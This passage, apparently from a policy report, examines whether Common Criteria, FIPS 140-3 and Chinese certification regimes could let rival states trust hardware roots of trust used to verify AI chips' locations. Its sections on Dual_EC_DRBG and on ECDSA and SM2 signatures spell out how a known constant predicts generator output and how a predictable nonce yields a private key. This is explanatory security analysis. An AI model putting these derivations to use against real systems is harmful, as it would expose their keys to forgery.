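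New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in October 2021, citing its small contribution to the scheme it shared with Australia. Singapore left the CCRA entirely in 2015 because it could not fund its programme properly, then returned as a consuming member in 2016 and became an issuer in 2019. None of the three said it distrusted other members. But an AI agreement signed in 2018 that named the UK as its certifier would have needed a new certifier within about a year.

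Individual certificates also expire. Since June 2019, the CCRA has listed each certificate on its website for five years, then archived it unless the maker obtains an extension. A long-lived agreement would have to provide for re-evaluation, ideally well before the certificates expire.

### A Huawei product certified in Spain

The ECC800 is a Huawei controller that monitors equipment such as power supplies and cooling in data centres. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (2021), which belongs to the country's intelligence service, certified its management software at EAL3 with flaw remediation (ALC_FLR.2). The certificate gives Huawei's address in Shenzhen. DEKRA, a commercial testing company, evaluated the software.

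China's absence from the CCRA did not prevent this, because recognition depends on which government issues the certificate, not where the maker is based. Huawei only needed a willing certification body in a member state. The same Spanish body that certified the ECC800 had also certified Huawei's 5G base-station software in May 2020.

Other members had to recognise only part of the ECC800 certificate. The sec-certs database entry *Huawei ECC800 software management component version V100R021C00SPC100* lists no protection profile for the product, so Article 2 limited recognition to EAL2 and flaw remediation. The table compares the main parts of the Spanish evaluation with that limit.

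| Subject | What Spain certified | What other CCRA members had to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A description of the software's main parts, with more detail on those that enforce security (ADV_TDS.2) | A more basic description (ADV_TDS.1) |
| Huawei's own tests | Tests of every security interface (ATE_COV.2) and of the main internal parts (ATE_DPT.1) | Tests of some security interfaces (ATE_COV.1) |
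| Huawei's development site | Measures to protect the design and code from tampering or theft (ALC_DVS.1) | Nothing |
| Resistance to attack | An attacker of Basic potential (AVA_VAN.2) | The same |
| Flaw remediation | A procedure for receiving reports and issuing fixes (ALC_FLR.2) | The same |

Japan, for instance, had to recognise that the software resisted a weak attacker and that Huawei had a procedure for fixing flaws. It did not have to recognise the finding about Huawei's development site, even though a rival would worry about tampering there.

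Recognition also did not oblige anyone to buy the software. A 2018 US law bars federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and the CCRA does not override it. NIAP, the US certification body, lists products as suitable for national security systems only if they meet profiles it has approved.

The requirements in Huawei's security target mostly concern logins, access rights, session limits and audit logs, and none concerns hidden functions. A foreign government would have 53 pages of public documents on which to base its opinion: a two-page certificate, a 13-page certification report and the 38-page security target. The certificate expired on 18 May 2026.

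A Chinese maker of AI accelerators could take the same route and have a root of trust certified in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia. US officials would then have a certificate from a government outside the dispute, which is a real improvement on a Chinese one. But they would see only the public documents, and the maker would have chosen both the laboratory and the country. An agreement could deal with both problems by naming the certification body in advance and requiring it to share its full reports.

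### European recognition at higher levels

European governments have gone further among themselves. The third version of their agreement, known as SOG-IS after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, dates from January 2010. It covers ordinary products up to EAL4, so Spain's European partners had to recognise the whole ECC800 certificate. Members recognise still higher levels in two "technical domains", which SOG-IS (2010) covers in an annex. These are smart cards and similar devices, which might include a root of trust, and hardware devices with security boxes.

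Members extended this recognition gradually. Germany, for example, recognises protection profile certificates issued by France from April 2010, by Italy from December 2010 and by Sweden from May 2013. It recognises Norwegian certificates from May 2013 only if a Norwegian laboratory did the evaluation. BSI adds that the signatories exchange information continuously through working groups.

Such exchanges are especially important for secure chips. If one laboratory discovers a new attack and doesn't tell the others, they will go on passing chips that the attack would break. Rival states would be reluctant to share attacks that might work on their own chips.

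The European Union has since turned the arrangement into law. The EUCC regulation, adopted in 2024, created a European certification scheme that builds on SOG-IS. It keeps Common Criteria as the standard and provides two assurance levels, "substantial" (AVA_VAN.1 or 2) and "high" (AVA_VAN.3 to 5). Every EU member state must recognise the certificates, including those at AVA_VAN.5.

The EUCC therefore offers the binding, high-level recognition that the CCRA lacks. But its members share a parliament, a court that can rule against them and decades of cooperation between their agencies. The United States and China share none of these, and could not create them just to certify chips.

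### A French-German agreement on short evaluations

France and Germany have a smaller agreement that two states could imitate more easily. It covers fixed-time certification, which France calls CSPN and Germany calls BSZ. The laboratory gets a set number of working days, usually a few weeks, to check a product's claims and try to break it. The maker supplies less documentation than for a full Common Criteria evaluation and knows roughly what the work will cost.

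The *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, restricts participation to government organisations. The participants undertake to improve their national methods based on a common approach to evaluation described in an annex. They also plan to develop trust in each other's technical judgement through open discussion.

Two rival states could copy the form without much difficulty. They could choose their own level of attack resistance and amend the method without consulting 34 other governments. The limited documentation might also appeal to makers that do not want a foreign state to see their designs.

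This method of evaluation suits rival states less well than allies. A few weeks of testing with little design information may be enough to find careless mistakes in a router, but probably not to match a determined owner's attack on an AI chip or to find a function that its maker has hidden. France and Germany can accept these gaps because neither expects the other to exploit them.

### The EU's proposal on high-risk suppliers

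European certification is now open to firms such as Huawei, but it may not stay open to all of them. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 law on which the EUCC is based. In its original form, the proposal would have let the Commission designate foreign countries as sources of cybersecurity risk and treat suppliers with ties to them as high-risk. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* lists grounds for designation that include a law requiring early reporting of vulnerabilities to the country's authorities and the absence of effective judicial or democratic oversight.

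The proposal would bar high-risk suppliers from having their products certified, TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high-risk suppliers* reports, citing the Commission's explanation. They also could not assess other companies' products, because the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) specify that an assessment body "shall not be a high-risk supplier". The same proposal would allow international recognition of certificates, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, so Europe could recognise more foreign certificates while refusing to certify some foreign makers' products.

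Member states have since reportedly dropped the power to designate countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported the change on 30 November and noted that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (2026) attributes the retreat to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove equipment they considered dangerous. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU would lose influence by failing to name its adversaries.

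It is unclear whether a company that regulators judged high-risk would still lose access to certification. The proposal is not yet law, since Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text. In February, DLA Piper expected adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027 (*EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities*, 2026).

If the bar survives and regulators apply it to Huawei, which also makes AI accelerators, European certification bodies would have to refuse to certify its chips before any laboratory had examined them. A buyer who distrusts a maker can do without its products, so this may be a reasonable way to protect European networks. But it would make Europe much less useful as a third party to an AI agreement, because the chips that most need outside examination are those whose makers the other side distrusts.

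## FIPS 140-3 validation of cryptographic modules

FIPS 140-3, the standard that the US government applies to its own encryption equipment, covers only cryptography, meaning how a product creates, protects, uses and erases secret keys. Common Criteria is broader and can cover almost any security function once somebody has written a profile for it. Location verification depends on a secret key, so a FIPS 140-3 certificate could support part of the claim that a chip is where it seems to be. Nvidia already has a certificate for an AI chip. But laboratories working to the previous version of the standard passed products with a random-number generator that US intelligence is widely believed to have sabotaged.

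### The US-Canadian programme

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Canadian centre is a branch of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the two have validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 have active certificates. US federal agencies that need to encrypt data must use a validated module, because NIST regards any other encryption as no protection.

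A cryptographic module is the hardware, software and firmware inside a stated boundary that performs the cryptography. It may be much smaller than the product that contains it. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server in which the validated module is only an internal card. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore first check where the maker drew the boundary.

The module must use NIST-approved algorithms. A separate programme tests each algorithm by checking its outputs for known inputs against the correct answers. The maker also hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the whole module and sends a report to the US and Canadian reviewers. The laboratory pays a fee, the report goes into a queue for review, and the reviewer usually returns questions before the two agencies issue a certificate. The certificate stays active for five years, or two if it is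 for an interim validation, which NIST introduced in 2024 to reduce a backlog.

NIST chooses the standard, accredits the laboratories through one of its own programmes and reviews their reports. This is convenient for a US agency, but a rival state would have to trust one US department at almost every step.

The standard has four security levels. Their main physical demands on a chip are as follows.

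| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque coating or package that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure that is difficult to break through without wrecking the module; security must also survive abnormal temperatures and voltages |
| 4 | A coating that resists removal, or an envelope that senses intrusion and erases the keys; the module must also react to abnormal temperatures and voltages and resist deliberately induced faults |

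The laboratory grades several areas separately, and the lowest grade becomes the overall level. Apple's key store for its own chips, for example, is awaiting validation at Level 2 overall, with Level 3 for physical security.

Level 2 would be of little use against a chip's owner, because its tamper evidence works only if someone honest inspects the chip, and an owner who has opened it will not report the damage. Even the higher levels differ from the smart-card ratings described earlier, because a FIPS laboratory mainly checks that the required defences are present and work as specified, and does not score how much effort it would take to defeat them.

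The standard also has a category for non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from a chip's power consumption. According to Encryption Consulting, the higher levels add tests for these attacks. But NIST's *Certificate #4880* and *Certificate #4915*, which cover two AMD security components, both mark the category as not applicable.

### An international text without international recognition

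FIPS 140-3 takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759:2017, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. China has a standard based on the same ISO text, but with its own national algorithms. American and Chinese laboratories could therefore follow similar instructions for much of their work, which would make their reports easier to compare.

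Neither ISO text obliges a government to accept another's results. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) names only two validation authorities, one American and one Canadian, and refers only to those countries' sensitive information. It is unclear whether any third state formally recognises the certificates. Corsec, a consultancy that helps makers through the process, calls FIPS 140 a globally recognised benchmark in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, but this apparently means that buyers elsewhere choose to rely on it.

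Chinese companies also seek FIPS 140-3 validation. At the end of November 2026, NIST was reviewing modules from Alibaba Cloud, Hikvision and Feitian, and two Beijing companies had modules in laboratory testing. Hikvision sought validation even though the 2018 law against federal purchases of Huawei's equipment also covers Hikvision's cameras.

### What a certificate would cover in a location feature

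Suppose a maker draws the boundary around an accelerator's root of trust. A validation would support some claims about it and leave others open.

| Part of the feature | What the validation would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | The module creates or loads the key by an approved method, protects it and can erase it | Whether the maker kept a copy |
| Signature | The algorithm gives correct results | Whether the signed message is true |
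| Random numbers | The module uses an approved generator | Whether the approved design has a hidden weakness |
| Tamper protection | The chip has the defences its level requires | How much a well-equipped owner would have to spend to defeat them |

The first row depends on where the key comes from. Certificate #4915, for an AMD security co-processor, carries a caveat that it gives no assurance about the security of keys loaded from outside. A root of trust that received its location key at the factory could well carry the same caveat, and the validation would then not cover how well the factory generated the key.

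The validation would also not cover the minimum signing time, which the distance calculation may depend on, or establish that the root of trust is still attached to the accelerator. FIPS 140-3 also does not require the laboratory to check the counter used for usage reporting. If the counter records 500 hours of computing when the chip has done 1,000, a validated module will still correctly sign the figure of 500.

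### AI chips and roots of trust with certificates

Corsec reports that Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator announced in 2022, has a Level 2 certificate, number 5446. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, so the H100's must have been issued at about the same time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the chip had been on the laboratory testing list since 22 February 2024. It therefore took about 29 months to go from that list to a certificate, and Nvidia brought out a newer generation of accelerators in that time.

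The certificate shows that AI accelerators can go through the programme. It is unclear how much of the H100 lies inside the module boundary, and Level 2 security would in any case be too weak to protect a location key from an owner who wants to extract it.

Nvidia has also submitted a module for Vera, a processor that works alongside its newer accelerators. *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), from sec-certs, shows the module under review from 16 September until at least 6 November. It was not among the modules NIST named on 30 November, but NIST leaves some modules off its public list, so the outcome is unclear. AMD lists server and desktop processors and networking chips among its certified products. It is also unclear whether any of AMD's AI accelerators has a certificate.

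A root-of-trust validation can cover very little. Certificate #4880, for example, covers the permanent start-up code of Pluton, a Microsoft security processor inside some AMD laptop chips, and lists only two approved algorithms, one for checking signatures and one for computing hashes (short fingerprints of data). A module with only these algorithms can reject altered firmware but cannot sign a location report. The certificate was interim and due to expire on 13 November 2026.

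### The 2026 transition and the queue

Until 21 September 2026, agencies could buy products validated under the older FIPS 140-2 for new systems. Under NIST's schedule, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates then moved to a historical list, and agencies may keep using those modules only in existing systems.

Many replacements were not ready. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. By the end of November, the number under review had fallen to 181, although NIST's *IUT List* still showed 226 in laboratories. The reviewers were therefore catching up, and many of the 181 were waiting for a laboratory to answer questions.

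The delay is a serious problem for firmware that changes often. At the end of November, reviewers were still examining Apple's modules for the operating systems it released in 2025, while a laboratory was testing those for the 2026 versions. If the maker of a location feature updated its firmware every three months, it would release nine newer versions in the 29 months that the H100 spent in validation.

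A module can lose its validated status after even a tiny change. In 2013 Steve Marquess of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used across the internet, published a one-line fix for a fault in its validated module and warned that anyone who applied it would no longer have a validated module. The programme now has shorter routes for minor changes and for fixes to published vulnerabilities, but the maker still has to submit those changes and fixes.

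FedRAMP lets cloud companies either keep the old module or install the new one before its validation is complete, provided they record the choice as a risk. Rival states would be uncomfortable with both options, because an old version may have a known flaw that the owner can exploit, and a new one may contain a function that nobody has examined. A maker could reduce the problem by putting the key and signing code in a small module that rarely changes and keeping the rest of the location feature outside it. The certificate would last longer but cover even less of the feature.

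### A random-number generator with a suspected back door

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four random-number generators that NIST approved in 2006. Its published design allows a back door, a secret number that would let whoever holds it predict the generator's output.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but there is no known practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step the generator has a secret number s and does two things:

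- it outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ;
- it takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

Suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so this person needs at most 65,536 guesses to reconstruct the point sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces. Such a d always exists, and whoever chose the two points could easily have chosen them so as to know it.

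This would be disastrous for location verification. A common type of signature, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number k each time. If a is the private key, z is a number computed from the message, and r and t are the two halves of the signature, then

a = (t × k − z) / r,

with the arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who can predict k can therefore calculate the location key from a single report. If the chip also sent out some raw random numbers, for instance when opening an encrypted connection, the holder of d could predict k. It could then forge reports that made an honest owner look like a smuggler.

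### How it got into validated products

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstruct the history from emails, drafts and leaked documents. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could open the back door. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected generating Q openly and had not allowed him to discuss it publicly.

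The generator's output was also measurably biased. Researchers in Norway and the Netherlands pointed this out in 2006, before NIST published the final standard. Releasing far fewer bits at each step would have fixed the bias and also closed the back door, but NIST did not change the design. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how the back door could work. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept the generator.

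The standard allowed users to generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but the validation rules required the NSA's points. When OpenSSL asked its laboratory whether it had to use them, the laboratory said yes. A vendor that replaced the suspect points would therefore have failed validation.

ISO did not catch the problem either. In 2003, when its own standard for random-number generators was well advanced, the US delegation objected to the entire draft and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG. Of the 24 voting countries, 19 had approved the earlier draft without the generator, but ISO's 2005 standard included it.

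By 30 August 2013 NIST had validated 401 implementations of its approved random number generators. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) found that 66 included Dual_EC_DRBG and six had no other generator. Many of the 66 probably never used it, because it was far slower than the alternatives. But it was the default in BSAFE, RSA Security's encryption library, which other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred option. McAfee told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, that three of its products used the generator and were vulnerable.

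Bernstein and colleagues also describe an experiment on how usable the back door was. Nobody outside the NSA knows d for the original points, so the researchers substituted points whose d they knew, then tried to break encrypted web connections. Against one version of BSAFE, they needed less than three seconds on a small computing cluster. Against another version and Microsoft's library, they needed one to three hours.

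The evidence that the NSA planted the back door deliberately is strong but not conclusive. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the back door was deliberate. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. His account is hard to reconcile with the validation rule, although NIST administered the rule and may not have understood its effect. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept d.

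Within days of the reports, NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014, with no transition period planned, and published the final version without it in 2015.

### Why a rival could not rely on correct testing

Part of the affair was a failure of testing. OpenSSL's version of the generator had a fault that made it unusable in normal operation. The fault did not appear in test mode, so this version passed the algorithm tests several hundred times, though better tests could have found the fault.

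The back door is more troubling because it required no mistake by any laboratory. The tests compared each product's output with what the standard required, so a product that implemented the standard accurately, including its back door, was bound to pass. A Chinese laboratory that repeated the tests on the same products would have got the same results. Letting a rival choose the examiner or see all the test reports would have made no difference either. The rival would have had to question the standard itself, particularly the origin of its constants.

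Two states could reduce this risk by choosing constants together. Each could pick a random number and publish a fingerprint of it, so that neither could change its choice after seeing the other's. They would then reveal both numbers and compute Q from the combination by a public method, so neither side would know d. They could also have the chip mix the outputs of two generators, one designed by each side. The result would be unpredictable as long as one generator was sound and the other had no access to its output. The chip could also sign each location report with both an American-approved and a Chinese-approved algorithm, so that a secret weakness in one would not be enough to forge a report.

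None of these measures would help if the maker built something different from the published design.

### What NIST changed

In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that Ron Rivest, one of the outside experts the committee consulted, thought the practical harm might be small because few people may have used the generator, but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable.

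Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, admits that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked and had played down outsiders' criticism. Under the reforms he lists, NIST would name NSA co-authors as authors, having sometimes mentioned them only in the acknowledgements. It would also publish all formal comments on its drafts and answer them in public, keep better records, and require public analysis of any NSA algorithm before adopting it. NIST finalised its new procedures in March 2016.

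These reforms would make a crude repetition harder, since outside cryptographers can now see more of who proposed what. Kelsey himself thought the procedural changes were mostly insufficient, and put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. NIST acknowledges that the law giving it its role in information security also directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA. The consultation has a legitimate purpose, because the NSA employs many of the government's best cryptographers and has to protect US systems as well as break into foreign ones. But a Chinese official cannot tell which of those two jobs a particular piece of NSA advice is meant to serve.

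## China's separate certification regimes

China runs several certification regimes of its own, so a Chinese official who distrusts American certificates can use Chinese ones instead. Some of these regimes are based on the same international standards, but Chinese agencies control the criteria, the laboratories and the results. The Chinese government says it needs them because the country depends on foreign hardware that might contain deliberate back doors, and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair makes that worry hard to dismiss. Foreign companies and governments have long objected that the regimes also protect Chinese firms from competition and could expose foreign designs to Chinese intelligence.

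Four regimes matter most for chips and servers.

| Regime | Legal basis | Body in charge | Products covered | Compulsory? | Open to foreign products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under GB/T 18336 | National standard | CNITSEC, the state evaluation centre | Any IT product with security functions | No | Yes, in principle |
| Network equipment and security products | Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies | Large routers, switches and servers, industrial controllers, and 34 kinds of security product | Yes, before sale | Yes |
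| Commercial cryptography | Cryptography Law (2020) | State Cryptography Administration and the market regulator | Security chips, cryptographic modules and similar products | Only for some products, though operators of important systems have reason to insist on it | Yes, if they use Chinese algorithms |
| "Secure and reliable" assessment | CNITSEC's guide (2024) and procurement policy | CNITSEC and the state secrecy evaluation centre | Processors, operating systems, databases and, since May 2026, AI chips | No, but many state buyers rely on it | Apparently not |

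### GB/T 18336, the Chinese Common Criteria

GB/T denotes a recommended national standard, so makers seek an evaluation only if they or their customers want one. The standard's 2024 edition, in force since November of that year, adopts the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 15408. Chinese evaluators therefore use the same assurance levels and requirement codes as German or American evaluators.

CNITSEC, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, described the process in a white paper for applicants, *信息技术产品分级评估业务白皮书* (2017), written for the previous edition. The center accepts applications at all seven levels. Evaluating an ordinary product takes about 20 working days at EAL1, 90 at EAL4 and 120 at EAL5. At EAL3 and above, the evaluators also visit the maker's premises, about 70% of the way through the work, to check how staff protect and deliver the product. At EAL4 and above, the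 maker must hand over the source code of the security functions. A panel of experts then reviews the evaluators' report, and CNITSEC issues a certificate valid for three years.

Much of the paperwork would be familiar to a Western laboratory. CNITSEC's instructions for EAL4 applicants, *分级文档编写指南 EAL4* (2017), call for a security target with the usual parts, from the security problem definition to the summary of how the product meets each requirement. An accelerator maker could probably submit nearly the same documents in Beijing and Bonn.

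The institutions differ more than the documents do. CNITSEC acts as both laboratory and certification body. It describes itself as an independent third party that represents no commercial interest. That may well be true, but a foreign government would be more concerned about its independence from the Chinese state. CNITSEC also argues that the shared standard gives its work a basis for international recognition, but China is outside the CCRA, so no other government has to accept the results.

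### CNITSEC and the Ministry of State Security

In a 2008 white paper, *信息系统安全测评业务白皮书*, CNITSEC says that the central authorities approved its creation and that its job is to analyse vulnerabilities and assess risks. The paper does not mention the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but foreign researchers have concluded that CNITSEC is part of that ministry. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, identified it in 2017 as the ministry's 13th Bureau.

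Recorded Future's evidence came partly from the national vulnerability database that CNITSEC runs. The database usually published new flaws faster than its American equivalent, but it was slower to publish some serious flaws that hackers linked to the Chinese state were exploiting. In 2018 the company reported that someone had since changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries, which hid the delays. The evidence is circumstantial but consistent with an agency that examines flaws for their value in espionage before warning the public.

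Western certification bodies also have ties to intelligence agencies. Canada's half of the FIPS programme and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre each belong to their country's signals intelligence agency, and Spain's certification body is part of its intelligence service. Their governments acknowledge this, whereas outsiders had to infer CNITSEC's position. A Chinese official could still reasonably ask why Beijing should accept certificates from an arm of Canadian intelligence if Washington will not accept them from an arm of Chinese intelligence.

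The connection creates a problem for foreign makers at EAL4 and above, because source code that helps an evaluator find flaws also helps an intelligence officer exploit them. Microsoft nevertheless gave CNITSEC access to Windows source code in 2003, under a deal that limited how the Chinese side could examine it. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days, often before a fix exists. In 2026, the European Commission proposed treating such laws as a sign of a high-risk country.

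### The dispute over compulsory certification

In January 2008 Chinese regulators announced that 13 kinds of information security product would need a compulsory certificate from May 2009. The list included firewalls, secure operating systems, intrusion detectors and the software on smart cards. Without a certificate, nobody could sell these products in China or import them.

The United States, the European Union and Japan objected, including at the World Trade Organization. Their companies feared that Chinese laboratories would demand source code and encryption designs. They also argued that other countries required such certificates only for sensitive government systems and let commercial buyers choose for themselves. China replied that it was protecting its users and national security, and that the rule applied equally to Chinese products.

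China partly gave way in April 2009, days before the deadline, by postponing the rule for a year and limiting it to purchases under the Government Procurement Law. The narrower rule took effect on 1 May 2010. It excluded private companies, as well as state-owned enterprises such as the big banks and telecoms operators, because the procurement law does not cover them.

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, undid this concession. It again made certification or testing a condition of sale, this time for "critical network equipment" and "specialised cybersecurity products". The 2023 catalogue lists 34 kinds of security product, up from 13 in 2008, and four kinds of network equipment. The change helped makers in one respect, because the Ministry of Public Security stopped issuing a separate sales licence for security products, so these products no longer had to be approved twice.

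The catalogue does not cover AI accelerators or most of the machines that contain them. A rack server counts as critical equipment only if it has at least eight central processors and meets minimums for cores and memory. A typical AI server has eight accelerators but only two central processors.

The compulsory standard for network equipment, GB 40050-2021, would still be a useful model for an AI agreement because it forbids undeclared functions and access interfaces, including those for remote debugging. The two Common Criteria profiles discussed earlier only assume that a root of trust has no malicious functions. A laboratory can search for open network ports and forgotten debug connections, but the ban does not make a secret command easier to find.

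China has also relied on makers' promises. The *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), in DigiChina's translation, graded information systems by how much damage an attack would cause. For systems at the third of five levels and above, the rules required operators to choose security products from Chinese-owned developers with Chinese core technology. The developer also had to declare that it had not deliberately left any back doors. This declaration gave the government grounds to punish a Chinese company that lied, but one from a company outside China's reach would provide much less assurance.

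### Commercial cryptography

The Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, reserves two classes of cryptography for state secrets and classifies everything else as commercial. Certification of commercial products is generally voluntary, but it becomes compulsory for products that affect national security or the public interest once regulators add them to the catalogue that covers network equipment. The law promises foreign-invested companies equal treatment. It also forbids officials to demand source code or other proprietary cryptographic information from companies, which on paper answers one of the main complaints of 2008.

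Under the State Cryptography Administration's rules on assessing the use of cryptography, *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), operators of important networks must protect them with commercial cryptography and have its use assessed regularly. Only institutions approved by the administration may carry out the assessments, which check whether the cryptography is compliant, correct and effective. This requirement gives operators good reason to buy products that already hold a Chinese certificate, even when certification is voluntary.

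The main Chinese standard for cryptographic modules is GM/T 0028, first issued in 2014. It is based on ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which is also the basis for FIPS 140-3, and keeps the ISO structure of four security levels and eleven areas of assessment, such as physical security, self-tests and key handling. The standard for security chips, GM/T 0008, has three levels.

The ISO text lets each country's approval authority replace certain annexes, including the lists of approved algorithms, key-generation methods and tests for non-invasive attacks. NIST and China's State Cryptography Administration each substituted their own lists. A manufacturer could therefore reuse much of its evidence about coatings, interfaces and start-up tests, but would need new evidence for the cryptography.

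| Task | Main US-approved methods | Main Chinese-approved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a location report | ECDSA, RSA, ML-DSA | SM2 |
| Compute a hash | SHA-2, SHA-3 | SM3 |
| Encrypt data | AES | SM4 |
| Generate random numbers | Generators built on AES or SHA | Generators built on SM4 or SM3 |

Both programmes certify a module in an approved mode, in which its security may depend only on algorithms from the programme's own list. The American list omits SM2 and the Chinese list omits ECDSA, so a root of trust that signs with just one of them cannot meet both programmes' rules. The maker can build in both sets of algorithms and let the owner switch between them, but then each certificate covers only one mode, which may not be the one in use.

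Signing every location report with both ECDSA and SM2, which was suggested earlier as a precaution against a weakness in either, might also avoid this problem. NIST's guidance allows an unapproved algorithm in approved mode if the maker does not claim that it provides security. The American certificate might cover the ECDSA signature and treat the SM2 signature as ordinary data, and a Chinese certificate might do the reverse. It is unclear whether either programme has certified such an arrangement.

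The two signatures would need separate sources of random numbers. SM2, like ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number k for each signature. If a is the private key and r and t are the two halves of the signature, the signer computes

t = (k − r × a) / (1 + a),

with the arithmetic again done modulo a fixed prime. Rearranging gives

a = (k − t) / (r + t).

Anyone who can predict k can therefore calculate the private key from a single signature, without seeing the message. If one generator supplied the secret numbers for both signatures, a back door in it would reveal both keys, and the second signature would add no security.

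The Chinese algorithms appear sound. ISO added SM2 and SM3 to its standards in 2018 and SM4 in 2021, and cryptographers outside China have studied all three without publishing a practical attack. But the SM2 standard recommends a particular mathematical curve, apparently without explaining where its constants came from. Nobody knows a way to hide a back door in such a curve as easily as in Dual_EC_DRBG, but an American reviewer could still fairly ask about the constants' origin, as Kelsey asked the NSA's side about those in Dual_EC_DRBG in 2004.

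### Chips with certificates from both sides

Chinese makers have obtained Western certificates mainly by submitting products that use Western algorithms. In August 2026 Sansec, a Chinese maker of security hardware, announced that it had received FIPS 140-3 certificate 5503, at Level 3, for a module that stores and uses keys. *三未信安取得FIPS 140-3 Level 3认证* (2026), the company's announcement carried by 中华网, lists AES, RSA, ECDSA, SHA-2, SHA-3 and three new NIST algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It does not mention SM2, SM3 or SM4, although these are standard in the equipment Sansec sells in China. Sansec presents the certificate as a way into overseas markets.

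Common Criteria is more flexible because it has no approved list of algorithms. The maker names the algorithms in its security target, and the certification body decides whether they are acceptable. Two secure chips from CEC Huada, part of a Chinese state-owned electronics group, have Dutch certificates that run to May 2029 and January 2031, according to sec-certs. It is unclear whether the same versions also hold Chinese cryptography certificates. Tongxin Microelectronics, a Beijing chipmaker, has advertised its THD89 chip as holding both a European certificate at EAL6 or above and a Chinese cryptography certificate at the second of the three chip levels.

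Such a chip contains circuits for both sets of algorithms. European evaluators attack the chip and the functions in its security target, and Chinese evaluators test the chip again with the SM algorithms. Makers of bank cards and passports can justify paying for both evaluations because they sell millions of chips in each market.

A root of trust for AI accelerators could follow the same route. Two certificates from opposing sides would be better evidence than one, since each state's own experts would have examined the hardware. But neither certification body relies on the other's work, and each may have examined a different version or configuration. An agreement would have to require both bodies to examine the same silicon and firmware. It would also need to cover how the two sets of algorithms interact, which each body might otherwise leave to the other.

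### The "secure and reliable" lists

The "secure and reliable" assessment (安全可靠测评), which guides what Chinese state bodies buy, is now the regime that covers AI chips most directly. CNITSEC runs it with the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center, which belongs to the state secrecy system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)*, the assessment's March 2024 guide covered processors, operating systems and databases. Makers apply voluntarily, and assessors consider a product's whole life, from research to after-sales service.

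China added AI chips to the lists on 26 May 2026. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) names nine training and inference chips from seven makers, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two from Alibaba. All nine received three-year ratings at Level I, the lowest of three grades. Chinese companies designed all of them, according to *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

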